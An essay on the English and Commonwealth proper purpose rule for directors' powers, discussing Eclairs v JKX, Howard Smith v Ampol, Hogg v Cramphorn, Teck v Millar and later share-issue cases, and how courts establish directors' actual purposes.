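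Briggs, who dissented, replied that the rule applies because the power is fiduciary, and that the power remains fiduciary even when the shareholder is at fault. He imagined a shareholder with 51% of a company who carelessly leaves something out of his answer. The directors suspend his votes and, before he can correct the mistake, push through a reorganisation with the support of the other 49%. The majority shareholder cannot undo it. Briggs thought it would be extraordinary if the directors could do this.

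Lord Sumption agreed and added other objections. He compared the power, on the majority's reading, to a blunderbuss that could hit innocent and guilty shareholders alike. A suspension harms shareholders who have done nothing wrong, because those who agree with the suspended investor lose his support. Even an investor who answered truthfully could be suspended, because Article 42 allowed the board to act on a reasonable but mistaken belief that an answer was false. That risk is considerable because the questions cover informal arrangements, which might amount to no more than "a nod and a wink".

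The majority also argued that the whole purpose of article 42 was to stop people from voting, so a reasonable belief that an answer was false was enough. JKX's barrister, Michael Swainston QC, put a version of this argument to the Supreme Court. He said the board could use the restrictions as a separate means of frustrating a raider's plans for as long as the raider withheld information.

Lord Sumption described this as treating the default as a "gateway". A false answer would allow the board to use the power for anything it honestly thought good for the company. He objected that directors could then suspend votes even if they attached no importance to the information, and might send out questions in the hope of a bad answer. The facts of *Eclairs* were close to this. The Court of Appeal majority thought the board's main motive in sending the notices had almost certainly been to impose restrictions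 later, although nobody had specifically challenged the notices on that ground.

Finally, the majority argued that a board normally sends disclosure notices because it suspects a secret plan, often shortly before a contentious vote, and will then want to keep its opponents from voting. If that motive invalidated the suspension of voting rights, boards would lose the power just when they needed it, and the majority feared that this would encourage deceit.

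This prediction about boards is convincing, and JKX's directors behaved as it describes. Lord Sumption accepted that directors in a battle for control will want to disable the other side, but saw this as the reason to confine them to the limited purpose of the power. He also thought they could comply, because directors can know that a suspension will help them, and even welcome the fact, without making it their aim. They may need legal advice to separate the effect from the aim, but boards that issue shares during a takeover have always had to do the same. Briggs added that a board which really wanted the information could use article 42 with "speed, determination and vigour". The majority had doubts about examining directors' minds in a fast-moving dispute, but Mann had heard the case within seven weeks and decided it within three months, while the interim order protected both sides.

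Lord Sumption answered the charge that the rule would reward deceit by distinguishing a shareholder's secrecy from its plans for the company. The board may suspend votes because it objects to the secrecy, but not if its real objection is to the plans, because that objection has nothing to do with disclosure and shareholders may challenge the management if they wish.

Langford and Ramsay trace the disagreement to two views of directors in a takeover. The Court of Appeal majority saw directors as the people who decide what is good for the company and then protect it. The Supreme Court was more sceptical, since directors are likely to lose their jobs if the raider wins. These views can affect the method as well as the result, because Lord Sumption's method includes the business context, which a court that trusts boards in a takeover may read differently from one that does not. In *Eclairs*,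 however, the text also favoured the Supreme Court. If the drafters had wanted a defence against raiders, it would have been odd to make the restrictions lapse a week after a raider gave an honest account of himself, when he would still be just as dangerous to the board.

### Powers without conditions

The power to issue shares gives a court much less evidence of its purpose. In *Smith (Howard) Ltd v Ampol Petroleum Ltd* (1974), a Privy Council case, a board had issued 4.5 million shares to a rival bidder, which reduced the combined holding of two shareholders from 55% to 36.6%. Unlike the power in article 42, the board's power to issue shares did not depend on a particular event occurring first, and no event brought it to an end.

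In *Howard Smith*, Lord Wilberforce rejected both sides' definitions of the limit as extreme. One side argued that any share issue was valid if the directors honestly made it in the company's interests. The other wanted the court to name a single purpose and strike down everything outside it. Lord Wilberforce thought that nobody could list the proper purposes in advance, because companies differ too much and nobody can foresee the situations their directors will face. He also thought that a phrase such as "for some corporate purpose" would not help much, because it mostly restates the general principle. Under his method, which *Extrasure* later divided into four steps, a court need only define "the, or some," limits on the power as well as it can, and then decide on which side of "a fairly broad line" the case falls.

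He therefore needed only to identify something the power was not for, rather than give a complete account of what it was for. The shareholders' majority was a part of the company's constitution separate from the directors' powers and "set against" them, according to the law report's summary, so the directors could not use their power over shares to destroy a majority or create a new one.

The bakery company Tarn shows why this caution is sensible. The earlier examples assumed that its power to issue shares was for raising money. Suppose the board issues 50 shares to a miller in exchange for his flour mill. The issue raises no money, so on a strict view it is improper, though nobody seems to have done anything wrong. A court would probably describe the purpose more widely, perhaps as obtaining what the business needs. The issue to the friendly supplier would still be improper, because Tarn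 obtained nothing it needed.

Briggs wrote in *Eclairs* that the dilution in *Howard Smith* fell outside "the capital-raising purpose" for which the directors held their power. He was probably using shorthand, since he had just noted Lord Wilberforce's refusal to limit the power to a single purpose. Taken literally, the phrase would make the purchase of the mill improper.

A general power to manage the business is broader still. Almost any sincere decision falls within its purpose, so the purpose rule adds little to the duty of good faith for managerial powers. Briggs said courts are slow to find special restrictions on purely managerial powers and give the greatest respect to the directors' skill and judgment. He thought more care was necessary with powers that can affect the constitution at shareholder level, such as powers to issue or forfeit shares or to suspend votes.

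The proper purpose rule may still add something if directors use a managerial power to make a decision that belongs to the shareholders. Suppose Ms Reed has called a meeting to replace Tarn's board. The week before, the directors sign a ten-year contract that hands all management of the bakery to a firm they trust, so that her new directors will have nothing to manage. Signing contracts is part of running a business, and the directors may sincerely believe the bakery will be safer. But they are trying to make the shareholders' vote ineffective. Lord Wilberforce's reason for condemning the share issue would apply here, even though nobody's voting power has changed.

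The power to recommend dividends is only partly managerial. The board decides how much money the business needs, but in *Ex parte Glossop; Re a Company (No 00370 of 1987)* Mr Justice Harman used a hypothetical to derive a limit on the power from the shareholders' claim to the profits.

### Would implied terms work better?

Writing before the Supreme Court decided *Eclairs*, Lim proposed that courts stop searching for purposes and instead ask, under section 171(a), whether the directors had broken an implied term of the company's constitution. To support controlling directors' discretionary powers through implied terms, he relies on *Equitable Life Assurance Society v Hyman* in the House of Lords and *Attorney General of Belize v Belize Telecom* (2009) in the Privy Council. He argues that implied terms supply a principled approach with built-in safeguards, whereas the purpose doctrine causes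 constant difficulty and rests on a conceptual mistake.

As a safeguard, a court will imply a term only if it is necessary, not just because it would be reasonable. Lim defends the *Belize* approach against critics who thought it let judges improve the parties' bargain. He also notes that a court cannot use outside circumstances to add terms to a company's articles. This protects people who buy shares later and know only the published articles. It would also rule out some evidence that a judge might otherwise treat as business context, such as what the founders had in mind.

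Swainston made a related argument for JKX. He said that any unstated limit on article 42 had to satisfy the test for an implied term. He argued that since directors must already act in good faith for the company's success, a stricter limit would rarely be necessary. Lim uses implied terms to explain why the directors lost in *Howard Smith* and *Hogg*, whereas Swainston hoped the necessity test would leave his clients' power almost unlimited.

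Lord Sumption replied that the argument rested on a mistake about the source of the rule. He accepted that courts may sometimes imply a term limiting directors to a proper purpose. But the rule is a principle of equity that applies to anyone with a fiduciary power, and it can restrict how they use it in ways that the document does not settle. A claimant therefore need not show that a limit is necessary to make the articles work. In the Court of Appeal, Briggs had said that courts had never used the test for implied terms in commercial contracts to find the purposes of directors' powers. He added that both the older law and the Act rest on the assumption that every fiduciary power has a purpose, whether or not anyone has written it down.

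This fully answers Swainston's argument, but only part of Lim's. Lord Sumption explained why the court may impose a limit, while Lim's complaint that the doctrine is difficult is also about how the court identifies that limit. On that question the two approaches have much in common, because both start from the words of the articles. However, a judge who required necessity would be more hesitant to find a limit that the words do not clearly support.

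If courts relied on implied terms, they would still have to examine directors' motives. A term that barred JKX's board from ever suspending votes before a contested meeting would be absurd, because that is when undisclosed alliances matter most. The term would have to bar only suspensions intended to influence the result, so a judge applying it would need to know why the directors acted. When the Privy Council found an implied term about share issues in *Tianrui* (2024), it drew the term's content from the directors' existing duty.

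### How broadly to state the purpose

Much of the argument in *Eclairs* was about how broadly to describe the power in article 42. The table lists four descriptions, from narrowest to widest.

| Purpose of article 42 | Would it cover suspending votes to win the resolutions? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| To make the shareholder answer | No | The board could do nothing about someone who would clearly never answer |
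| To deal with the failure to disclose and its effects | No | The line between a purpose and a welcome consequence is fine |
| To protect the company from people who hide their plans | Yes | The restrictions end once they disclose, even if their plans have not changed |
| To promote the company's success | Yes | The limit is the same as the duty of good faith |

A court that could choose freely among these descriptions could reach whatever result it liked. In *Eclairs* the terms of the article limited the choice. The description must be wide enough to cover what the drafters plainly wanted the board to do, which is why Lord Sumption did not limit the purpose to inducing an answer. It must also be narrow enough to explain the conditions they attached, which counts against treating the article as a general defence. A court can reject the widest description for any power, because it would make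 section 171(b) redundant alongside section 172.

A power to issue shares on any terms has no such conditions, so a court cannot tell from the text whether its purpose is raising cash, obtaining assets or strengthening the business. Strengthening the business could cover almost anything, including finding a friendlier majority shareholder. In such cases the limit comes mostly from the division of powers between the board and the general meeting. This division guides a court well when the board has plainly interfered with a decision that belongs to the shareholders, but much less when no such decision is at stake. The outcome may then depend on how the judge chooses to describe the power's purpose.

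Drafters can reduce the uncertainty by stating a power's purpose in the articles. If article 42 had expressly allowed the board to suspend votes to defeat a raid, Lord Sumption would have reasoned from different wording. A court might still have read that wording narrowly. He called the power draconian and said one would expect something more than the directors' good faith to limit it.

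## Whether resisting a takeover can be a proper purpose

Articles rarely specify whether a board may issue shares to keep out a bidder, and judges have disagreed about it. In *Hogg v Cramphorn* (1967), an English judge held that a board may not, even if the directors act honestly. In *Teck Corporation v Millar* (1972), a judge in British Columbia declined to follow that decision and held that directors may use their powers against a takeover if they believe, in good faith and on reasonable grounds, that it would substantially damage the company.

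### Cramphorn's honest board

The directors of Cramphorn Ltd had ordinary business reasons for not wanting the bidder, a Mr Baxter, to take over the company. *An Investigation into the Doctrine of Proper Purpose* (Prest, 1989), a master's dissertation at the University of Cape Town, takes these reasons from the judgment: Baxter had no experience of the company's kind of business, he would change the nature of its trade, and his offer would unsettle the staff.

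The trustees who received Cramphorn's ten-vote shares were the chairman, an employee and the auditor. They paid with a loan that ultimately came from the company's own funds, so the issue raised no new money. Mr Justice Buckley found that the issue's primary purpose was to secure control for the directors and people "whom they could confidently regard as their supporters".

In *Hogg v Cramphorn Limited*, Buckley reasoned from the rights of the majority. He agreed with the judge in *Piercy v S Mills & Co* (1920) that majority shareholders are entitled to have their views prevail for as long as they hold a majority. He said that unless a majority is oppressing the minority, a court will not interfere with its constitutional rights or let directors do so. The directors' belief that the majority would harm the company was therefore irrelevant "even if well-founded".

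Prest considers this a new doctrine. In his reading, the earlier share cases depended on bad faith. In *Punt v Symons* (1903), for example, executors held 6,300 of a company's 11,000 shares and had the right to appoint and remove directors. The two directors issued eleven shares to five new shareholders and called a meeting to abolish that right. The resolution passed on a show of hands, nine to three. The executors' shares would have counted in a poll, but the articles required five members to demand one. The judge said the directors had not issued the shares in good faith for the company's general advantage.

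*Fraser v Whalley* fits this reading less well, because the court's objection to creating votes for a coming meeting did not depend on dishonesty. An official inquiry into the Savoy Hotel company, which Prest also describes and which came before *Hogg*, fits it less well too. The Savoy's directors feared that a buyer would turn one of its hotels into offices, although offices would have earned more. They had the hotel sold to a new company, whose voting shares went mostly to trustees of a staff benevolent fund, and leased it back on condition that it remained a hotel. They had used powers of management, and no Savoy shareholder had lost a vote. The inspector, Milner Holland, accepted that the directors were not trying to keep their jobs, but still thought the scheme "in principle not distinguishable from an issue of shares to affect voting power", since no future board could reverse it.

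### The copper mine in *Teck*

Afton Mines was a small company with copper claims near Kamloops in British Columbia. *Afton struggle revolved on equity bonus* (Shaw, 1972), a newspaper report of the judgment, describes how companies like this get a mine built. A major mining company supplies the money and expertise, and takes a block of the small company's shares as its bonus. The parties fought over who would get this contract, which they called the "ultimate deal", and how many shares would go with it.

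Chester Millar, the engineer who ran Afton, preferred Placer, a major mining company, to its rival Teck. In March 1972 he agreed to sell Placer 100,000 shares when it was offering $3 each, although Teck would have paid $4. Placer eventually paid $3.50 because the Vancouver Stock Exchange insisted. Placer had already brought several mines into production, and a Teck executive conceded that Placer was ten years ahead of Teck.

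Teck could not get the contract by negotiation, and Millar's group would not sell it their shares. On 8 May, Teck began buying shares in the market. By the end of the month it had 50.7% of Afton and had called for a shareholders' meeting. The directors realised they would soon lose control. On 30 May their solicitor telephoned Placer and offered it the deal for a 30% bonus, half of what it had asked for in March, and Placer accepted that afternoon. Afton signed with Canex, a Placer subsidiary, on 1 June. If Canex chose to put the mine into production, it would receive enough new shares to hold 30% of the company, and Teck's holding would fall to about 35%.

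Teck sued, relying on *Hogg*. It accepted that the directors had not acted purely out of self-interest and might well have thought that defeating Teck's majority was best for Afton.

In *Teck Corporation Ltd v Millar*, decided in December 1972, Mr Justice Thomas Berger found for the directors. He concluded that directors may consider the reputation, experience and policies of a group seeking control, and what would happen if it succeeded. He quoted an Australian judge who thought it "unreal" to say that directors should take no interest in people they honestly believe are not seeking the company's good. Directors may use their powers to protect the company if they decide on reasonable grounds that a takeover would cause substantial damage, but a court may infer that their purpose was improper if they have no such grounds.

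The judge treated the March share sale as important evidence because it showed that Millar had preferred Placer long before Teck owned any shares in Afton. He also thought the June contract was, if anything, a good one for the company.

### What the two judges disagreed about

Buckley and Berger both required good faith and accepted that the directors before them had acted in good faith, but they disagreed about what makes a purpose improper. Buckley thought the power to issue shares had its own limits, which an honest wish to help the company could not extend. Berger thought a purpose was improper only if it was not to serve the company's interests. On that view, the purpose rule adds little to the duty of good faith.

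Buckley and Berger also disagreed about what a majority is entitled to. Buckley treated the majority's right to prevail as part of the company's constitution, which directors had to leave alone. Berger said a majority can replace the board but gains no other legal right by being a majority. Until the shareholders replace them, the directors run the company and are not the majority's agents. *An attempt to rationalize Teck Corp’s departure from Hogg*, a blog post from the Allard School of Law, defends Berger on this point. Millar wanted the best partner for the mine before Teck had a majority, and his purpose did not change when Teck acquired one.

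Berger was stricter than Buckley in one respect, because he required the directors to have reasonable grounds for their fears. A judge who applies his test therefore has to form some view of the bidder, whereas Buckley never had to decide whether Baxter would have been bad for Cramphorn.

The choice between Buckley's and Berger's approaches can decide whether a share issue stands, as the bakery company Tarn shows. Its directors issued 200 shares to a friendly supplier because they thought Ms Reed's managing director would ruin the business. Buckley would set the issue aside without looking into the managing director's record. Berger would consider that record, and would probably let the issue stand if the managing director had already bankrupted two bakeries.

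### How *Howard Smith* treated *Teck*

Berger gave judgment on 8 December 1972. Six days later, in Sydney, Mr Justice Street set aside the share issue in *Howard Smith v Ampol*, in which the directors had also acted without self-interest. When the case reached the Privy Council in 1974, Lord Wilberforce had both *Hogg* and *Teck* to consider.

Lord Wilberforce did not overrule either case. According to Prest, he distinguished *Teck* as a case about management, which is the directors' business. Afton needed a partner to build its mine, and in that industry the partner normally took shares. Lord Wilberforce said that a court should not question the correctness of a management decision, such as one about raising finance, if the directors reached it in good faith. But he saw no such decision behind the allotment in *Howard Smith*, because Street had found that its primary purpose was to break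 up a majority.

*Howard Smith* therefore supports the result in *Teck* but gives little support to Berger's test. If honest and reasonable concern for the company were enough, the Privy Council would have needed to ask whether the directors had reasonable grounds for preferring Howard Smith's bid, which was the higher one. Some judges have read the case as more favourable to *Teck*, including Mr Justice Wilson, who dissented in *Whitehouse v Carlton Hotel* (1987) when the High Court of Australia struck down an allotment meant to pass control to the founder's sons.

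### Two Australian decisions in between

Australian judges were already developing a position between a strict capital-raising rule and a test of good faith. The High Court of Australia's *Ngurli Limited v McCann* (1953) concerned four small family companies that Clifford Southcott had set up to avoid income tax. Of the 61 shares in each company, Clifford kept one, which carried control during his life, and gave thirty each to his sister, Mrs McCann, and her daughter. Each company also owed him money, £4,199 when he died in 1948. He left the controlling share and the debts to his brother Horace.

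On 20 December 1948 Horace, as the only director, held three board meetings for each company. He repaid the debt, issued 4,199 new shares so that the same money came back as capital held for him, and only then declared a dividend of £598. The sister's side of the family got less than £9 of that, when before the issue they would have received about £588. The new shares were issued at £1 each, though the old ones had been worth over £26 each for tax purposes.

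Horace had complied fully with the articles, but the High Court set the allotments aside because he had thought only of himself. The judges said that a director may benefit incidentally from a share issue, but must use the power to raise capital for the company as a whole. He must not use it so that some shareholders or their friends can "wrest control of the company" from the others. *Ngurli* did not involve an honest board, so it does not decide between *Hogg* and *Teck*, although the remark about control supports *Hogg*.

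Directors may issue shares for reasons other than raising capital, so long as the purpose is to benefit the company as a whole. The High Court of Australia said so in *Harlowe's Nominees Pty Ltd v Woodside (Lakes Entrance) Oil Company NL* (1968), rejecting the idea, which *Ngurli* could also suggest, that raising capital is the only proper reason. Woodside, an oil and gas explorer, issued nine million shares to a large oil company. A shareholder who had been buying in the market, and who held between 10% and 17% of Woodside's shares, complained that the company had no immediate need of money and that its directors wanted to stop him gaining votes. The trial judge found that the directors wanted to make the company financially stable, and the High Court upheld the issue.

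This can be reconciled with *Hogg*, although Prest finds it difficult. In the passage he quotes, the High Court contrasted a purpose that benefits the company with one of "maintaining control of the company in the hands of the directors". Woodside's board won because the trial judge did not believe that it was defending itself. *Harlowe's* recognised more proper purposes, but resisting a takeover was not one of them.

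### Canada after *Teck*

The leading Canadian decision on directors' duties in a change of control is the Supreme Court of Canada's in *BCE Inc v 1976 Debentureholders* (2008). The board of BCE, a telecommunications company, had agreed to a $52 billion buyout by a group led by a teachers' pension fund. The buyers would borrow heavily, and BCE's subsidiary Bell Canada would guarantee about $30 billion of the debt. Shareholders were to receive some 40% more than the market price, and almost 98% of their votes were in favour. But the guarantee made Bell Canada's existing bonds riskier, and they lost about a fifth of their value. The bondholders said that the board had treated them unfairly.

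The debentureholders lost in the Supreme Court of Canada. According to the law firm Osler's *Key Lessons from the BCE Decision* (2008), the court confirmed that directors owe their duty to the corporation and not to any one group. It therefore rejected the American *Revlon* duty, which requires a board that is selling the company to get shareholders the best price. *Canadian Lawyer*, a legal magazine, explains that directors may consider the interests of employees, creditors, consumers and the environment as well as those of shareholders. A law firm commentary on the website Mondaq emphasizes the court's support for the business judgment rule, the principle that judges should generally defer to a board's reasonable business decisions.

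This is the language of *Teck*, in which directors decide what is good for the company and judges check that the decision was reasonable. The federal statute supports this approach, because it requires directors to act honestly and in good faith with a view to the corporation's best interests and has no separate paragraph about purpose. But *BCE* did not decide whether a board may dilute a hostile majority. No BCE shareholder lost votes to a friend of the directors, and the shareholders approved the sale. Canadian boards also have to satisfy the securities regulators, whose policy on takeover defences is based on the interests of the target's shareholders, and who can reject a defence that passes Berger's test in court.

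### Purpose in five statutes

Several legislatures elsewhere in the Commonwealth have written the purpose rule into statute. The table compares the UK's Companies Act 2006, Australia's Corporations Act 2001, New Zealand's Companies Act 1993, South Africa's Companies Act 2008 and the British Virgin Islands' Business Companies Act 2004.

| Provision | Wording on purpose | Is purpose a separate duty? | What follows from breach |
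|---|---|---|---|
| UK, s 171(b) | "only exercise powers for the purposes for which they are conferred" | Yes; good faith is in s 172 | The same civil remedies as under the older case law |
| Australia, s 181(1)(b) | "for a proper purpose" | Yes; good faith is in paragraph (a) | Civil penalties as well as the older remedies; a crime if the director was reckless or intentionally dishonest |
| New Zealand, s 133 | "A director must exercise a power for a proper purpose" | Yes; good faith is in s 131 | Civil remedies; a court can restrain a proposed breach |
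| South Africa, s 76(3)(a) | "in good faith and for a proper purpose" | A distinct requirement, but in the same paragraph as good faith | Liability for the company's loss, on common law principles |
| British Virgin Islands, s 121 | "powers as a director for a proper purpose" | Yes; good faith is in s 120 | Civil remedies; a court can restrain the breach or set the decision aside |

All five statutes make it difficult to argue that good faith is enough. Prest argued in 1989 that company law did not need a doctrine of proper purpose, but his own country's parliament enacted one in 2008. The statutes do not mention takeovers, however. Under the UK wording, a judge looks at why the board was given its power. The wording "a proper purpose" is looser, and a lawyer relying on *Teck* could argue that protecting the company from serious harm is a proper purpose. Judges in these countries have mostly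 interpreted the words in line with *Howard Smith*, which makes that argument hard to win if the directors' only aim was to change the balance of votes.

### Two recent share issues

In Singapore, Justice Tan (2025), in *Nanyang Commercial Management Pte Ltd v Matex International Ltd*, considered a share issue by Matex, a textile dye supplier, whose timing was very suspicious. Nanyang became Matex's largest shareholder in January 2025, with 29.86%, having paid 2.7 cents a share. In April the shareholders, including Nanyang, authorised the board to issue new shares for whatever purposes it thought fit. Nanyang then fell out with the founder, who was the chief executive, and his son, the other executive director.

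On 7 July Nanyang called for a meeting to remove them both. Four days later Matex agreed to issue new shares to two business acquaintances of the family at 1.71 cents each. One would get 14.88% of the company and the other 14.06%. A holding of 15% would have needed shareholder approval under the stock exchange's rules. Nanyang's stake would fall to 21.22%, while the founder, his son and the two acquaintances would together have more than 41%.

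Matex accepted that it had no pressing need for money. It said it wanted partnerships with the newcomers' businesses, a fashion technology company and a clothing supplier, and had to sign before a one-month ban on dealing in its shares. Tan was sceptical because Matex had been talking to one of the two for about five years and could have signed at almost any time. Matex was also selling shares at a discount three days after claiming to have a buyer for Nanyang's shares at 2.7 cents.

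He nevertheless declined to find an improper purpose. Following *Howard Smith* and *Harlowe's*, he held that a share issue is not improper merely because the company does not need capital. An earlier Singapore judgment had seemed to contradict this, but he read it as a point about evidence, that a hurried issue by a company with plenty of cash is suspicious. Deciding whether Matex's directors really wanted partnerships required a trial with witnesses, and Nanyang had chosen a quicker procedure that relied on written statements.

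Nanyang would have won anyway, because the board had not followed the company's constitution. The resolution needed a majority, but only three of the six directors had signed it, and too few directors attended a meeting the next day to cure the defect. Tan could establish this excess of power from the documents, without deciding what anyone had intended. He would have stopped the share issue until a valid board resolution or the shareholders approved it. But the parties had already settled. The two executive directors resigned, Matex cancelled the issue, and both sides asked the judge to publish his reasons.

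Tan also doubted whether Singapore should adopt the implied term from *Tianrui*, which lets a diluted shareholder sue on the articles when directors issue shares in breach of duty. He thought shareholders had enough other remedies but left the point open.

In *IsZo Capital v Nam Tai Property* (2021), from the British Virgin Islands, the court did decide the question of purpose. IsZo, an American investment fund, had called for a meeting to replace directors of Nam Tai, a property company operating in China. The board responded with a large private sale of new shares, mainly to a subsidiary of Kaisa, the Chinese developer that was already the biggest shareholder. Nam Tai said it needed the money. After a trial, the court found that the real purpose was to keep Kaisa in control, and it set the share issue aside. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision later that year.

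### Weighing the two answers

The facts of *Teck* are a good argument for Berger's approach. In an internal memorandum, Teck contemplated a bonus of 40% for building the mine, even after it had bought control. As majority shareholder, Teck could have chosen the directors who negotiated that bonus with it. On those figures, Teck would have ended up with about 70% of Afton and the other shareholders with about 30%, compared with the almost 35% they kept under the Canex contract. A rule that forbids directors to resist such a buyer protects the majority's vote at the expense of everyone else. The directors owe their duty to the company, and they may be the only people able to see the danger and act on it.

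Prest adds that directors are central to a modern business and know its interests best. If shareholders dislike what the board does, he says, they should use their powers in general meeting. But a board that issues shares to its friends before the meeting has taken that remedy away. This seems to me the weakest part of his case, and this kind of share issue is what Buckley's rule deals with best.

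Berger's requirement of reasonable grounds does not help much either. Cramphorn's directors had sensible reasons for distrusting a bidder who knew nothing about their trade, and they might well have met the requirement. Most boards facing a bid could find similar reasons, and most would believe them. Under *Hogg*, a judge does not have to decide whether the bidder would run the company badly, a question judges are not well placed to answer.

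*Hogg* also leaves a worried board with more options than its critics suggest. The directors can argue against the bid, or ask the shareholders to approve a share issue, as Buckley allowed Cramphorn's board to do. They can also keep making genuine business contracts, including ones that happen to dilute the bidder. If a new majority starts plundering the company, the minority can go to court, an option Buckley expressly left open. Such a case may be slow and expensive, and it comes after the damage has begun, so some companies that would have been saved under *Teck* will not be saved under *Hogg*. That is a real drawback, but a smaller one than letting every sincere board choose the shareholders who elect it.

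This view supports the decision in favour of Millar and his colleagues, because Afton needed somebody to build its mine and they honestly chose Placer. It also supports the decision against Cramphorn's directors, because their share issue did nothing for the business except keep Baxter out. But a board can usually find some business reason for allotting shares to a friendly party, as Matex's did, and a court then has to decide whether to believe it.

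## How a court finds the directors' actual purpose

When a board gives a respectable reason for its decision, a court has to decide whether that reason is the true one. This part of the test is subjective, so directors cannot defend a decision by arguing that a sensible board might have made it for a good reason. Lord Sumption said in *Eclairs* that a court may consider only purposes actually in the directors' minds.

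Nobody can observe a purpose, and directors who are being sued have an interest in describing theirs favourably. Judges therefore look at what the directors wrote and said at the time, how they answer questions in court, and whether their actions fit the reason they give. Much of this evidence is objective, although the test concerns the directors' subjective purpose. The leading authority is *Howard Smith v Ampol* (1974), in which four directors testified that they had only wanted to raise money. The trial judge accepted that they had sought nothing for themselves, but he did not accept their account of why they had acted.

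### The fight for Millers

R W Miller (Holdings) Ltd, known as Millers, was an Australian company with two tankers under construction. According to the law report of the Privy Council's decision, Ampol Petroleum bought 29.8% of Millers in May 1972, paying $2.27 a share. Bulkships, a company associated with Ampol, owned another 25.1%. On 15 June Ampol offered to buy all the shares in Millers at the same price.

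Millers' managing director and some of his colleagues did not want Ampol to control the tankers. They had been talking to another company, Howard Smith, first about selling it the tankers and then, when that proved difficult, about a takeover of Millers. On 22 June Howard Smith announced that it would offer $2.50 a share in cash, or a mixture of cash and shares worth $2.76. The next day Millers' directors unanimously decided to recommend that shareholders reject Ampol's offer as too low.

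Howard Smith was offering more money, but Ampol and Bulkships announced that they would act together and reject any offer for their shares, so its bid could not win more than about 45% of the company. Howard Smith then asked Millers for 4.5 million new shares. On 6 July the board agreed by a majority and immediately issued the shares at $2.30 each.

Millers received about $10.35 million. The number of its shares rose by half, from roughly 9 million to 13.5 million, which changed the voting strength of each group:

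| Shareholder | Before the allotment | After the allotment |
|---|---|---|
| Ampol and Bulkships | 54.9% | 36.6% |
| Howard Smith | None | 33.3% |
| Everyone else | 45.1% | 30.1% |

Howard Smith could now win control by persuading enough of the other shareholders to sell, without buying a single share from Ampol or Bulkships.

The directors appeared to have a good case. Millers needed capital. Lawyers had told the directors that this need was the only proper ground for issuing shares, and the directors had carefully matched the number of shares and the amount of money to the company's requirements.

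Ampol sued, and Mr Justice Street heard the case in Sydney. A newspaper report, The Press' *Judgment reserved* (1972), reported 16 days of evidence from nine witnesses and 13 days of argument, which makes 29 days, though Lord Sumption put the trial at 28. Six weeks after the hearing ended, Street set the allotment aside.

### Why the judge did not believe the directors

Street began with the need for money, which he found was urgent but not yet critical. Such a need explains why a board would look for capital, but the directors still have some choice about where and when to get it.

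He then considered that Millers usually raised money by borrowing. A board that only wanted capital would probably have borrowed again, or at least had a financial reason not to. Millers' board instead chose a method that also changed who controlled the votes.

The timing further weakened the directors' explanation. They allotted the shares two weeks after Howard Smith announced its bid, and after the holders of 55% of the shares had made that bid hopeless. Lord Sumption considered it decisive that the directors would not have raised capital by issuing shares, or would not have done so then, if they had not wanted to turn the majority into a minority.

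The deal was also unusual for a company that only needed funds. Millers could have offered new shares to all its shareholders in proportion to their holdings, which would have given Ampol and Bulkships the chance to keep their majority. Instead, it issued all the new shares to one of two rival bidders, at 20 cents a share less than that bidder had said it would pay existing shareholders.

Any one of these facts could be innocent, since companies sometimes stop borrowing and bring in a large new investor. But a wish to break up the majority explained why the board issued shares, why it did so in July and why it chose Howard Smith, while the need for capital explained none of these choices. Street concluded that the primary purpose of the allotment was to reduce Ampol's and Bulkships' holdings so that Howard Smith could go ahead with its takeover.

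The directors lost despite having taken legal advice. The advice showed that they knew the rule, but it also gave them a reason to present the allotment as a way of raising capital, whatever their actual purpose. For the same reason, their careful calculations are consistent with either purpose. Lord Mance made a related point in *Eclairs*, warning that courts might need to be cautious when directors claim that they would have made the same decision with good legal advice.

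### What the Privy Council approved

When Howard Smith appealed, Lord Wilberforce had to reconcile Street's reasoning with the principle that judges do not second-guess management decisions, such as how to raise money. If Street had set the allotment aside because he thought a loan would have been better for Millers, he would have been making a management decision himself.

Lord Wilberforce said that a court may examine a business need to decide whether to believe the directors. It is "entitled to look at the situation objectively" and estimate how pressing the need was. If the need was real but not urgent or critical, the court may have reason to doubt directors who say they acted solely to meet it, particularly if what they did was "unusual or even extreme". Street had decided that the need for money did not explain what the board did, without deciding that Millers should have borrowed.

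In practice the two questions can be hard to keep apart, because a judge who thinks a decision was commercially foolish may find it easier to disbelieve the people who made it. Lord Wilberforce's wording gives directors some protection. He said only that a court *may* doubt them, and they can still explain themselves. Millers' directors, for example, could have answered the point about borrowing by showing that the banks had turned them down. It also matters that Street had heard the witnesses. In the Matex case, by contrast, Justice Tan thought the timing of a share issue suspicious but would not find an improper purpose from written statements alone.

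### A share issue with payment deferred

A board's explanation can also look doubtful when the company desperately needs money but the deal does little to provide it. Smith (2021), in *TMO Renewables Ltd (in Liquidation) v Timothy Stephen Kenneth Yeo*, heard a claim that four directors had rigged a shareholders' vote by issuing new shares. A major shareholder, Sinoside, had proposed resolutions to change control of TMO's board, for a vote on 28 October 2013. Before the vote, the board issued 75 million ordinary shares to a new investor. The investor could vote the shares against Sinoside but could defer payment for up to two years. TMO went into administration, a form of insolvency, on 19 December.

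TMO's liquidators alleged that the directors had issued the shares to keep control of the board and to make existing shareholders think that a "cornerstone investor" had put a substantial sum into the company. The liquidators claimed compensation for the business that TMO could have developed under a new board. The directors defended the claim at a trial in March 2021.

Whatever the truth of those allegations, the terms of the issue raise the same question as the allotment at Millers. Millers needed Howard Smith's money, but not urgently enough to explain the allotment. TMO's need was urgent, but the investor could vote immediately and did not have to pay for two years. Those terms are consistent with a plan to win the vote, though they do not prove one. Directors of a failing company might honestly accept an investor's promise because nobody is offering cash, or because they hope a named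 backer will attract others. A court would want to know what other offers the board had, who proposed deferring payment, and what the directors said to one another about the vote.

The trial also took place more than seven years after the share issue. By then a director may sincerely misremember what he wanted, so documents from the time become more important. Lord Mance similarly thought that the directors' exchanges before or during the decision would probably reveal a board's principal purpose.

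### Purpose, foreseen effect and welcome effect

Suppose that the board of Tarn, the bakery company, issues 200 shares to the friendly supplier for cash and spends the money on a second bakery. Ms Reed again loses her majority, and that loss could be any of three things:

- **A foreseen effect.** The directors have done the arithmetic and know she will lose her majority. They don't mind either way, because they want the bakery.
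- **A welcome side effect.** The directors want the bakery, and they are also delighted that Ms Reed will no longer be able to install her managing director. But that is not why they issue the shares.
- **The purpose.** The directors issue the shares to take away her majority. The bakery gives them something to put in the minutes.

The directors break the purpose rule only in the last case, assuming as before that the power is for raising money. The shares, the price and the minutes could be the same in all three cases. As Lord Sumption put it, the law cannot expect directors to show "a lofty indifference" to the implications of what they do.

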